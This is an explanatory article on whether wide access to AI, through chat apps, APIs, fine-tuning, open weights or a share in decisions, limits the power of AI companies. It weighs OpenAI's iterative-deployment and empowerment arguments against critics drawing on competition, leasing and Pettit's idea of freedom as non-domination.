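# Does giving everyone access to AI limit the power of AI companies?

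## What it means to give people access to AI

Access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model can mean anything from typing questions into a chat app to holding a copy of the model and being free to change it. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly sell access close to the chat-app end of this range. OpenAI, the best known of these companies, argues that spreading AI widely and cheaply through a series of gradually stronger releases keeps power from concentrating in a few firms, including OpenAI. It calls this approach iterative deployment. Its critics reply that people get to use the models while the company keeps control. Much of the disagreement is about what people receive when they get access.

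OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a duty to pursue a stated mission as well as its shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the reorganisation left the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the company, Microsoft with about 27%, and current and former employees and investors with the remaining 47%. Those proportions may have changed since, as OpenAI has continued to raise money. Although the Foundation received a minority of the shares, it alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. However, *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, found in October 2026 that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI plans to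 list its shares on the stock market. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from investors, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

### Training, running and weights

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers and calculates a probability for every word fragment that might come next. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is random too. Training software then feeds the model passages of text, measures how far each prediction was from the fragment that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments, the model predicts well enough to write essays and working software. The developer then trains it further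 on graded examples, and its tone and its refusals of certain requests come mostly from this further training. After that, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model again.

Training a model takes far more compute, meaning capacity on specialised chips, than using it to produce an answer. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment of text, and training takes about six. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and is trained on 10 trillion fragments. Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ operations, while an answer of 1,000 fragments takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³, or 2 × 10¹⁴. The training run therefore takes as much computation as 30 billion answers. (Many current models use only part of their weights for each fragment, which lowers both figures.) This difference lets a company sell the use of a model for very little, even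 though few organisations could afford to make one. It also explains why the weights matter so much, since anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it.

### From chat app to shared decisions

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of ways to share models, from closed models that only a chosen few may even know exist to open models that anyone can download in full.

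Most people use AI through a chat app, which sends their text to the company's computers and returns an answer. The company chooses the model and writes its standing instructions. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's own software send the requests, thousands at a time if needed, so developers can add their own instructions and build products on top of the model. Some companies also let customers adjust a hosted model by supplying examples, which the company's system uses to train a private version. That version stays on the company's machines, so the customer can use it but never holds its weights.

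All of this is hosted access, and it leaves the host with considerable power. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot odd activity, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access, and discontinue the model. They count these as safety measures and want the strongest models to remain subject to them. For a customer, the same list roughly covers the ways a service can change or stop.

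An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as the gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025. As Toh and Jain point out, the host loses its powers over a downloaded copy. The holder can run it privately, retrain it, remove its safeguards or pass it on, possibly without the developer knowing. It is also hard to share weights with only some people. Seger and colleagues report that Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case, but a week later the weights had leaked and anyone could get them.

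Weights alone do not show how a model was made. To learn that, an outsider needs the training data and the training code. With both, they could in principle check what went into the model or build another, but they would still have to pay for the computing power. The French government covered this cost for BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, by funding the project. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, coordinated more than 1,000 volunteer developers over a year.

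A share in decisions means a say in which models a company builds, who may use them, at what price and under what rules. It belongs at the far end of the scale because it can affect models that do not exist yet, which no download can. But it does not include the other forms of access. A person might have a vote on a model's rules without an account to use it, or have a full copy of last year's weights without any influence over next year's.

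### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often describe wider access as "democratising" the technology. Seger and colleagues found that people use the word for four separate aims. One is democratising use, which means making AI easier for many people to get and operate, for example by cutting its cost or designing simpler interfaces. Another is democratising development, which means letting more people help design and build AI through shared models, grants of compute, courses, or tools that need no programming.

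Democratising profits means sharing the money made from AI more widely. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast, "that is a failure". Taxation is one remedy. Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI firms would bind themselves in advance to give away a meaningful part of their profits in any year when those profits exceeded a large fraction of world output, such as 1%. Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions such as whether to build a system, who may use it and which risks are worth taking.

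These aims can conflict. If the public would rather keep a system out of general circulation, governing it more democratically means fewer people can use it. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI for drug discovery. Fairly few people, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would gain much from using it directly, and the same software can find new toxins for chemical weapons. Access could be limited to a restricted group while the benefits still reached everyone who needed the medicines.

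Seger and colleagues warn against treating democratisation as another word for accessibility, and prefer "broad accessibility" when a speaker means only that everyone can get the product. Wide access may do good or harm, and they consider it democratic when the people it affects would choose it. A company that releases a model to everybody on its own authority has made that choice for them. For example, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, objected to a "centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology, and used this point to justify making his firm's image model freely downloadable. He did not address who should make such an important decision, or how.

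Seger and colleagues also rank governance above the other three aims, which is easier to dispute. Someone who thinks about AI the way most people think about books may hold that individuals have a claim to use it whatever a majority prefers. It is also not obvious whose majority should count for a product sold across the world. Seger and colleagues concede part of this difficulty, noting that existing democratic institutions can decide only for their own territory and that open consultations draw whoever chooses to take part. They suggest a panel chosen by lot to mirror the affected population, which could in theory be the population of the world. The distinction between the aims holds up without the ranking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar distinction when he wrote that the benefits of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that could match people at most kinds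 of work), access to it and its governance ought all "to be widely and fairly shared".

### Use and control, power to and power over

Using a model means getting answers or work from it, while controlling it means being able to train, alter, price, restrict or withdraw it. A person with a chat account can use the model but not control it. A customer who adjusts a hosted model has a little control, with the company's permission. Someone who has downloaded the weights has nearly complete control of that copy, but none over whatever the company builds next.

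Political theorists make a related distinction between "power to" and "power over". Power to is the ability to get things done. One party has power over another to the extent that it can change what the other does, or is able to do, whether or not the other agrees. Everyone's power to do things can grow at once, as it did when most people learned to read. Power over is more of a contest, since a supplier can dictate less when its customers can bargain harder.

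A company that controls a model often has power over people too, but even complete control gives it no such power if nobody needs the model. Its control matters more when people depend on the model, and less if they can switch to a rival without losing much. A cheap and useful service can therefore let users do more while also increasing what they would lose if the company cut them off. Which effect is larger depends on their alternatives. Users can also gain power over one another. An employer who monitors staff with AI gains power over them, and it is not clear that giving each employee a chat account would offset that.

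### An invented example: one clinic at each level

A hypothetical clinic in a farming town has four doctors and many patients who read Somali better than English. The doctors want every patient to go home with a clear letter in the language that patient reads best.

A nurse using a chat app removes the patient's name from the consultation notes, pastes them in, asks for a letter in plain Somali, and has a Somali-speaking colleague check it. This works, but it is slow. The company can raise the subscription price, tighten its rules on medical questions, close the account, or switch overnight to a different model that writes stiffer, odder letters. Any of these would be a nuisance, and the clinic would go back to its old leaflets.

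With an API, a part-time programmer connects the model to the clinic's record system so that it drafts a letter after each consultation. The doctors save perhaps half an hour a day and fill it with more patients. The AI company can do everything it could do before, and can also cap the number of requests or retire the version that the programmer tested. Because the clinic has now arranged its working day around the service, it may have to pay a price rise that it would once have ignored. The company loses most of this leverage if the programmer has written the software so that the clinic can switch to another company's model within a week.

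Next the clinic customises the hosted model with 2,000 letters that its staff have corrected. The drafts now need few changes. But the adjusted weights are stored on the company's computers, so if the company retires the underlying model, the clinic loses its version too. It would still have the 2,000 letters and could use them to start again with another host.

The clinic then downloads an open-weight model, buys a machine to run it on, and retrains it with the same letters. Patient records now stay in the building, and the clinic can still generate letters when its internet connection fails. The company that made the model cannot monitor this copy, change its price or switch it off. The company can still decline to release a successor, or offer one only as a hosted service, which would force the clinic to choose between its ageing model and a newer one it doesn't control. The clinic also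 takes on work that the host used to do, such as fixing the model when a letter gives the wrong dose.

If the developer also publishes the training data and code, the programmer can look up how much Somali medical writing the model was trained on and find that there was almost none, which explains some of its persistent mistakes. The clinic cannot afford to train a better model from scratch, but forty clinics and a university might together be able to train a small one. The company could not stop them and would have no duty to help them.

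Finally, suppose the clinic goes back to the API, and an association of clinics wins seats on a body that must consent before the company changes its rules on medical use or withdraws a model that clinics rely on. The clinic has no weights and could not run the model itself, but the company can no longer drop the service alone, and the same protection would cover next year's model. If the body can only give advice, the company can still do everything to the clinic that it could when the nurse was pasting notes into the chat app.

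## OpenAI's case that wide use spreads power

OpenAI has made its argument in pieces since 2015, in essays, blog posts and interviews, most of them by Altman. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, came closest to putting it in one place. Assembled from all of these, at its strongest and close to the company's own wording, it goes like this:

1. AI will let people do far more than steam engines or electricity did, so it will be one of the main sources of power.
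2. Either a handful of companies will hold that power or people at large will, and it is much better for people at large to hold it.
3. AI tools in people's own hands make them more capable. They can learn, build things and start businesses without waiting for money, credentials or permission.
4. Releasing gradually stronger models gives society time to understand each one, adapt to it, and object or regulate while the stakes are still low.
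5. Falling prices and more compute can put these tools within everyone's reach.
6. A society of many capable people stands up to shocks and bad actors better than one where a few hold most of the capability.

Therefore, releasing AI step by step, cheaply and to as many people as possible keeps power from gathering in a few companies, OpenAI included.

OpenAI's argument assumes that AI companies have less power over people when their tools let people do more. Being able to do more often does limit the power others have over someone. In a dispute over an unreturned deposit, for example, a landlord with a lawyer usually beats a tenant without one, but a tenant who can get competent legal advice for free is much harder to cheat. If the same happens in disputes with employers, insurers and government offices, a good deal of power shifts to individuals without anyone voting on it. Critics doubt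 that the advice also limits the power of the company that supplies it.

### From open source to staged release

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders wrote that AI should extend individual human wills and be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. Altman and Elon Musk, then the co-chairs, explained why in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI, so that no small group could have overwhelming power. Levy asked whether this might also empower a villain. Altman replied with an early form of the argument that many capable users make society more resilient. He thought it far more likely that many AIs would hold off the occasional bad actor, just as most people are decent and together contain those who aren't.

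At the time, the founders meant to publish their research and make their software open source. So the argument originally supported giving the technology away, which would have let people control it as well as use it. OpenAI now applies the argument mainly to models that it hosts.

OpenAI's practice of releasing models in steps goes back to GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published the weights of only a smaller version, about a twelfth of the full size. It released three larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the complete model. During that time it watched for misuse and found no strong evidence of it. In *Our principles*, Altman calls the original worry misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he calls "one of the most important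 things we've figured out".

GPT-2 is weak evidence for staged release, though. If the full model was harmless, releasing it all at once would have done no harm either, and the episode is no test of whether a staged release would catch a dangerous model in time. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's full weights, but it kept the weights of its successor, GPT-3, private and offered access to the model through an API in 2020.

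Altman gave the fullest reasoning for gradual release in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where he argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because people and governments learn from systems they have used. OpenAI releases a model, users find out what it does well and badly, employers and legislators respond, and OpenAI applies what it has learned to the next model. Nobody has to get everything right at the first attempt, and people can work out what they want before mistakes do great harm. Altman mentioned the idea that access also spreads power only briefly, listing "decentralized power" among benefits that include better research and a wider range of people contributing ideas.

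This process depends on models improving slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Sam Altman told a conference in September 2026 that the model behind ChatGPT at its launch could barely carry on a conversation, while current models write complicated software and prove some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics (Constantin, 2026, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*). He said the models had come further and faster than people expected. That progress took less than four years, and the European Union's AI Act took more than three to get from proposal to law. Even a fairly quick legislature may therefore still be regulating the previous generation of models when the next one arrives.

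OpenAI's leaders also argued that preventing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was not a realistic option. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, argued that the cost of building it falls every year and the number of groups trying keeps rising. Stopping it would therefore take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they wanted the public to set the limits democratically and users to have "a lot of control" within them. If development can't be stopped, what remains to be decided is who will control the resulting AI. Critics think this still leaves out some of the options.

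### Making intelligence cheap

In 2025 Altman turned to the economics. His essay *Three Observations* starts from three claims:

- The intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
- The value to society of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

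As an example of falling costs, Altman says the price of a token, or fragment of text, dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He seems to have named the wrong model. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens and GPT-4o at $5, a sixfold drop. The 150-fold figure roughly fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released two months later at 15 cents. GPT-4o mini did about as well as the original GPT-4 on many tests, so his broader claim that costs fell steeply still holds.

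Together, the three observations support the case for wide access less than the falling price does alone. Let intelligence be I = log₁₀(B/p), where B is what someone spends and p is a price that falls tenfold a year. Spending ten times as much buys one more unit of intelligence, and each year's price cut gives everyone one more unit for the same spending. A company that spends $2 billion a month spends 10⁸ times as much as a household that spends $20 a month, so it has eight more units of intelligence. A year later both have gained one unit, and the gap is still eight. If value rises faster than exponentially with intelligence, the company's advantage in value grows even though its lead in intelligence stays the same.

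OpenAI could reasonably reply that a household doesn't train its own model. Like every other customer, it uses one that cost billions to make, and only the compute spent on running the model depends on the user's budget. This reply holds as long as the model on sale is about as good as the company's best.

Altman suggested narrowing the remaining difference by giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", a personal allowance of AI use, or by continuing to lower the price. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT already uses seven times as much computation as a typical user.

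In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman predicted that the price of intelligence would eventually fall to near the price of electricity. He put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys enough electricity for nearly 20,000 such queries, so on this view the cost of running a chatbot should exclude hardly anyone. Altman also proposed that developers first solve alignment, which means reliably getting AI to act on what people want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Wide distribution of superintelligence would therefore have to wait for a solution to alignment, which nobody has yet found.

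Fidji Simo wrote the essay *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* shortly before joining OpenAI to run its consumer products. Simo (2025) argued that every major technology can either widen access to power or concentrate it further, usually among people who already have money, credentials and connections. Simo listed six things that AI could make widely available: knowledge, health, creative expression, economic freedom, time and support. After falling ill with a poorly understood chronic condition, Simo hired a tutor from Stanford to teach biology and genetics. Few patients could afford that, but a chatbot that explains lab results and offers second opinions could give them much of the same help.

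Simo's evidence is mostly about usefulness. For example, in a 2024 OpenAI survey, 90% of users said ChatGPT helped them understand complex ideas more easily. That supports the claim that AI makes people more capable, at least by their own account. But all six items are things a person can do or have, and none is influence over the company that provides them.

In January 2026 OpenAI gave the name "capability overhang" to the gap between what AI can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from it. OpenAI wants the whole world to work on reducing this gap, and its own measures include an API for developers and a free, ad-supported version of ChatGPT. Under this concept, underuse is the main inequality to worry about, and more use of AI is the natural solution.

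### The "ring of power" and the statements of spring 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off and hurt nobody. Altman responded with a personal blog post. He wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He also admitted past mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

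The post is best known for a comparison with *The Lord of the Rings*, in which a magic ring lets its owner dominate others and corrupts almost everyone who touches it. Altman wrote that AGI has "a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it, and makes people do crazy things". As PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* explains, the ring stood for the ambition to be the one who controls AGI, not for AGI itself. Altman blamed that ambition for much of the drama between AI companies. He proposed sharing the technology through individual empowerment and democratic institutions. OpenAI wanted "to be a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power".

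That last phrase is a weak commitment, because a company could hold most of the power over AI without holding all of it. PC Gamer also asked why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim is to democratise AI. One answer is that any company making something important will have some influence over it. It is harder to say how much influence would be too much, and Altman gave no figure or test for that.

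In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman wrote that either a few companies could hold the power of superintelligence or people could hold it "in a decentralized way". He said OpenAI aimed to put truly general AI in as many hands as possible, and listed five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability.

Under universal prosperity, Altman used the aim of cheap access to explain some OpenAI decisions that look strange, such as buying huge amounts of compute while its revenue was still fairly small and pushing for data centres around the world. More capacity should lower the price, which should bring in more people. Altman did not discuss how the same purchases also make OpenAI harder to compete with.

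On 8 June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a plan for the company. It circulates under two titles. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) has the same opening and argument as the text that ThePrint's *What are Sam Altman's current plans for 'phase 3' of OpenAI?* calls "Built to benefit everyone: our plan". OpenAI was filing to sell shares to the public at about the same time, so prospective investors were probably among the plan's readers.

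The plan opens with electricity arriving in a rural American town in the 1920s. Before that, people hauled water, washed clothes by hand and did much less after sunset. Electric light lengthened the day, pumps and refrigerators took over some of the hardest housework, and radio brought in distant news and music. The benefits came slowly and unevenly. Altman and Pachocki say the larger effects came from what people later did with electric power, including advances in medicine and computing. By the end of the century, they write, average lifespan had risen by about 23 years and average income, after inflation, by about 50%. The income figure is oddly low, since American output per person more than quadrupled between 1920 and 2000.

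Altman and Pachocki tell the history of electricity as a story about access. They leave out the state commissions that regulated what power companies could charge, and the federal loans that helped farmers set up their own electricity cooperatives in the 1930s. They come closer to covering such measures in a footnote on cars, where they define AI resilience as everything a society sets up to anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption by AI. They compare it to the seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests that made mass car ownership tolerable.

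They describe OpenAI as entering its third phase, after starting as a research group and then becoming a product company. Its task now is to make advanced AI abundant, affordable, safe and easy enough for everyone to use. Its three main goals are a personal AGI for every person on Earth, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and an automated AI researcher. They also make the resilience argument in its most general form, writing that history shows concentrated power to be fragile and shared power to make societies "more resilient, adaptable, and free". They give no examples, and there are some on both sides. A country with many centres of power can survive one bad ruler, but it may also be slow to act together in an epidemic.

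### Two dangers

By late summer, Altman was presenting wide use as protection against both ambitious companies and excessive safety measures. In a podcast with David Senra on 23 August, he said that people should "deeply control the future". Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that Altman worried about people so alarmed by the risks of AI that they would trade away a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, chief executive of rival Anthropic, which has restricted access to some of its strongest models.

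Altman also admitted to Senra that, more than three years after GPT-4's release, access to AI was changing the economy more slowly than he had once thought. He still expected the greatest boom in small businesses anyone had seen. The delay is important to the overall argument because it means that millions of people can have a capable tool for years before it noticeably changes their economic position.

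In a mid-September post on X, Altman warned both that humans could lose control of AI and that AI could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as looking for a "narrow middle path" on which neither AI nor a small group of people gains too much control. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also welcomed a federal framework for AI safety. Constantin reports that the next day, at the September conference mentioned above, he said the world was right to fear that some AI companies could gain too much power, exert undue influence on the economy and push a worldview on people.

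OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* (2026) went further than most of the company's earlier statements, which promised people the use of AI. It accepted that something has gone wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people. But it held that individuals should also have "broad access and control" over nearly every aspect of the tools they use to exercise their freedom, and that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. That is much more control than a ChatGPT subscriber has. Taken literally, it would at least include being able to keep a model that the company wanted to retire.

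### The November dispute over keeping people in charge

The September post had added AI itself as a third possible holder of power. In the autumn, companies began to argue about this publicly. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued against what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry shared this view because they thought such a future was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good. OpenAI put the lecture on its website on 18 November, though Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, marked it as his own opinion.

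Altman took the same side. Early in the month he made the remark quoted in the title of Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. In an interview with the *New York Times* on 18 November, he said that he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", but disagreed about the risks and how to prevent it. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he thought control could pass to AI accidentally or deliberately.

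A week later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, contrasted these remarks with some Anthropic employees' reported view that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Amodei's past comments about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Amodei rejected this account the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and as saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Both chief executives have therefore said publicly that they want people in charge, and they differ more over how many decisions people can safely delegate.

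Wide access does little by itself to ensure that people make their own decisions. Even if a billion people each had a personal AGI, they could still let the same model decide for them, and a company that shaped the model would then influence all of them. The June plan addresses this danger in principle. Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should continue to decide what is worth doing.

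On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they treat empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, so under this plan the spread of useful tools would help determine how powerful the models are allowed to become.

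OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI did write that it would rather give up on superintelligence than let it take away humanity's control of its own future. In 2023, Altman and Brockman had treated not building superintelligence as close to impossible.

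In the November post, OpenAI also credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, a premise that the earlier statements mostly left unstated. The argument needs this premise because a user's new capability directly limits the power of landlords and employers, but it limits an AI company's power mainly if the user can get the same capability from another supplier.

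### What OpenAI concedes

OpenAI accepts that access is not enough. In *Our principles*, Altman wrote that, besides giving everyone access, "key decisions about AI" must be made through democratic processes and on egalitarian principles, not by AI labs alone. This largely accepts the distinction that Seger and colleagues drew between democratising use and democratising governance. In 2023, OpenAI had already hoped that the world's institutions would agree on wide bounds for the use of AI and leave users plenty of discretion within them.

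The June plan calls for an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary, but neither it nor *Our principles* names a public body that could overrule OpenAI. OpenAI has released and priced products to provide the access it promised, while its promise of democratic decisions is still mostly a statement of intent.

Altman has also implied that cheap access to AI may not be enough to spread its economic gains. In *Three Observations* he wrote that technology does not seem certain to increase equality, and that the balance of power between capital and labour could "easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. *Our principles* adds that governments may have to consider new economic models so that everyone can take part.

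OpenAI's largest concession is that it might limit access. Altman wrote that the company could imagine periods when it would "have to trade off some empowerment for more resilience". In 2023, OpenAI had similarly warned that the dangers of release, such as empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, might one day outweigh the benefits and lead it to change its plans significantly.

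This trade-off is in tension with the claim that widely shared power makes society more resilient, since if that were always true, there would be no need for one. Altman's examples suggest when the claim holds. A model that finds flaws in software can help thousands of programmers fix them, so more users can mean more defenders. But if a model makes it easier to create a new pathogen, one malicious user might do damage that millions of well-meaning users could not quickly undo. Altman proposes countermeasures that work against any pathogen, but these take time to build. Until they exist, the resilience argument supports wide access to some capabilities and restricted access to others.

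OpenAI would make that judgement about its own models. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, so users should at least learn the reasons if the company decides to give them less.

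## The critics' case that users do not share control

Most of OpenAI's critics dispute the claim that people gain power by using AI. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and West, 2025) is a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in the technology industry. It argues that the question should be whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful.

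These critics also doubted that AI was very useful. In June 2025 they wrote that no profitable use of it was foreseeable, which now looks wrong. But their worry about power doesn't depend on those doubts, and if anything it becomes more serious as the models improve.

### The option missing from Altman's choice

In *Our principles*, Altman presents a choice between a few companies "using and controlling superintelligence" and people at large doing so. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he leaves out a third option, a market of many competing providers. Without that option, OpenAI can describe itself as decentralising while remaining a central supplier.

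Altman's phrase does not distinguish between using AI and controlling it, though one can be widespread without the other. A secret weapons programme has few users and few controllers. Many governments jointly control the particle accelerators at CERN, near Geneva, but only a few thousand physicists use them. Anyone can use email, and thousands of organisations run their own servers, so both use and control are widespread. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, but one company controls it. Putting AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" rules out the weapons programme model, but it is consistent with either spreading control among many organisations, as with email, or leaving it with one company, as with ChatGPT.

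OpenAI has since filled some of this gap. In their June plan, Altman and Pachocki wrote that a good future could not be one where a few institutions control most of the capability and gains, and they listed "open ecosystems" and public oversight alongside access. The November statement credited competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI also has real rivals. The objection therefore holds against the choice as Altman first put it in April, but the dispute is now about how much competition there is.

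Brennan and colleagues think there is less competition than the number of chatbots suggests. The leading companies of 2025 were nearly the same as those of 2023. Of the two main newcomers, OpenAI was backed by Microsoft, and Anthropic by Amazon and Google. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest that had taken a fraction of the compute to train. Share prices fell, but Brennan and colleagues argue that the firms renting out computing capacity were safe either way. If compute stays scarce, they can charge high prices for it. If models become more efficient, each answer costs less to produce, so people ask for more of them.

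The second possibility is known as the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who noticed that better steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If the cost of an answer falls by 90%, total spending doubles when people ask for 20 times as many answers, but halves when they ask for only five times as many. The argument therefore depends on a forecast about demand. Even if the forecast is right, a cloud company with growing revenue has limited power over customers who can switch to another provider.

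Others question OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise, 2026) observed that OpenAI was warning against concentrated power after becoming one of the most powerful companies in the industry, and suggested that the warning might be a reaction to political pressure and looming regulation. That could well be so, but a warning made for selfish reasons can still be true.

### Leased access

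Even with many suppliers, users might only be renting access to AI. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) argues that companies lease access to large models "but the control remains with the owner". In Rehak's view, when companies speak of democratising AI, they mean only letting other businesses use it.

Rehak argues on practical grounds that large models, like nuclear power, can be run only by large central bodies. Besides paying for computation, the developer has to collect data from around the world, check and sort it, and pay people, many of them in poorer countries, to grade the model's answers. Because data and models age, the developer must keep paying for all of this. Rehak thinks that free software tools and mid-sized downloadable models do little to change this.

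OpenAI's leaders saw early on that benefiting from AI was different from controlling it. In January 2016, weeks after the company's launch, Sutskever wrote in an email that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Rehak, who quotes the passage, says that only OpenAI gets to decide what this means in practice.

But a lease can give the user a good deal of security. A tenant with a ten-year contract, a fixed rent and a court to enforce both may be safer than a homeowner who has fallen behind on the mortgage. Similarly, in the comparison with nuclear power, a household can't run a reactor, but in many countries the law stops the power company from cutting off its electricity without good reason. Rehak is right that the owner keeps control of a leased model, but how much power this gives the owner over users depends on the terms of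 the lease and who can enforce them.

### The doorkeeper

Suppose the terms are generous and the company never changes them. On one old view of freedom, the user may still not be free. The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to revive this view, which he traces to the Roman republic and therefore calls republican. (It has nothing to do with the American party.)

*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares three accounts of free choice by picturing options as doors. On the account Pettit attributes to Thomas Hobbes, a choice is free if the door the person wants to go through is open. Isaiah Berlin saw that a prisoner could then become free by learning to enjoy prison, so he required all the doors to be open, including those the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut the doors at will, because even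 a person with an indulgent doorkeeper can go through them only with the doorkeeper's permission.

Pettit calls this freedom as non-domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes an earlier, more exact definition: one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave still has to keep the master happy, and would be better off with a legal right to leave than with an even kinder master.

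According to Pettit, someone can interfere with an option by removing it, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading people about it. A company that hosts a model could close an account, raise the price, or train the model to describe a rival's product slightly unfairly. Users would probably find the last of these hardest to detect. It is less clear whether the company could do any of them with impunity, since it may face lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers.

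Hamilton applies the definition to advertising and social media algorithms, not to hosted models. In one of his examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browsing window so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise for his partner. He has changed his behaviour to get around someone else's system, even though nobody has stopped him from doing anything. A small software firm might similarly drop a product idea for fear that its AI supplier would launch a competing one. Hamilton argues that users have few ways to hold such companies to account and that national regulators struggle with firms that operate across borders and change their products quickly.

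OpenAI could reply that people are free to refuse ChatGPT, and Pettit himself accepts that an offer someone can refuse adds an option and takes none away. A baker who might stop selling bread tomorrow doesn't dominate the town, and perhaps ChatGPT is like the baker. This reply works as long as people can go back to what they did before. The hypothetical clinic could not easily go back, because it had filled the time it saved with more patients. It also helps if users have several suppliers, because then no supplier can cut them off unless all of them act together.

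A better reply accepts Pettit's standard and applies it to everyone else in the user's life. The tenant with free legal advice, for instance, depends less on the landlord's goodwill. Someone who relies a little on a distant software company may well be less dominated overall if doing so frees them from several close and demanding masters. Critics who look only at the relationship between user and supplier miss this.

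The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the standard itself. They argue, roughly, that a power takes away little freedom if its holder is unlikely to use it. OpenAI earns money by keeping its customers, so on their view its ability to cut people off matters less than Pettit would say. The disagreement is partly about whether OpenAI's incentives and leadership will stay much as they are, because people who expect them to change will want protection that doesn't depend on them.

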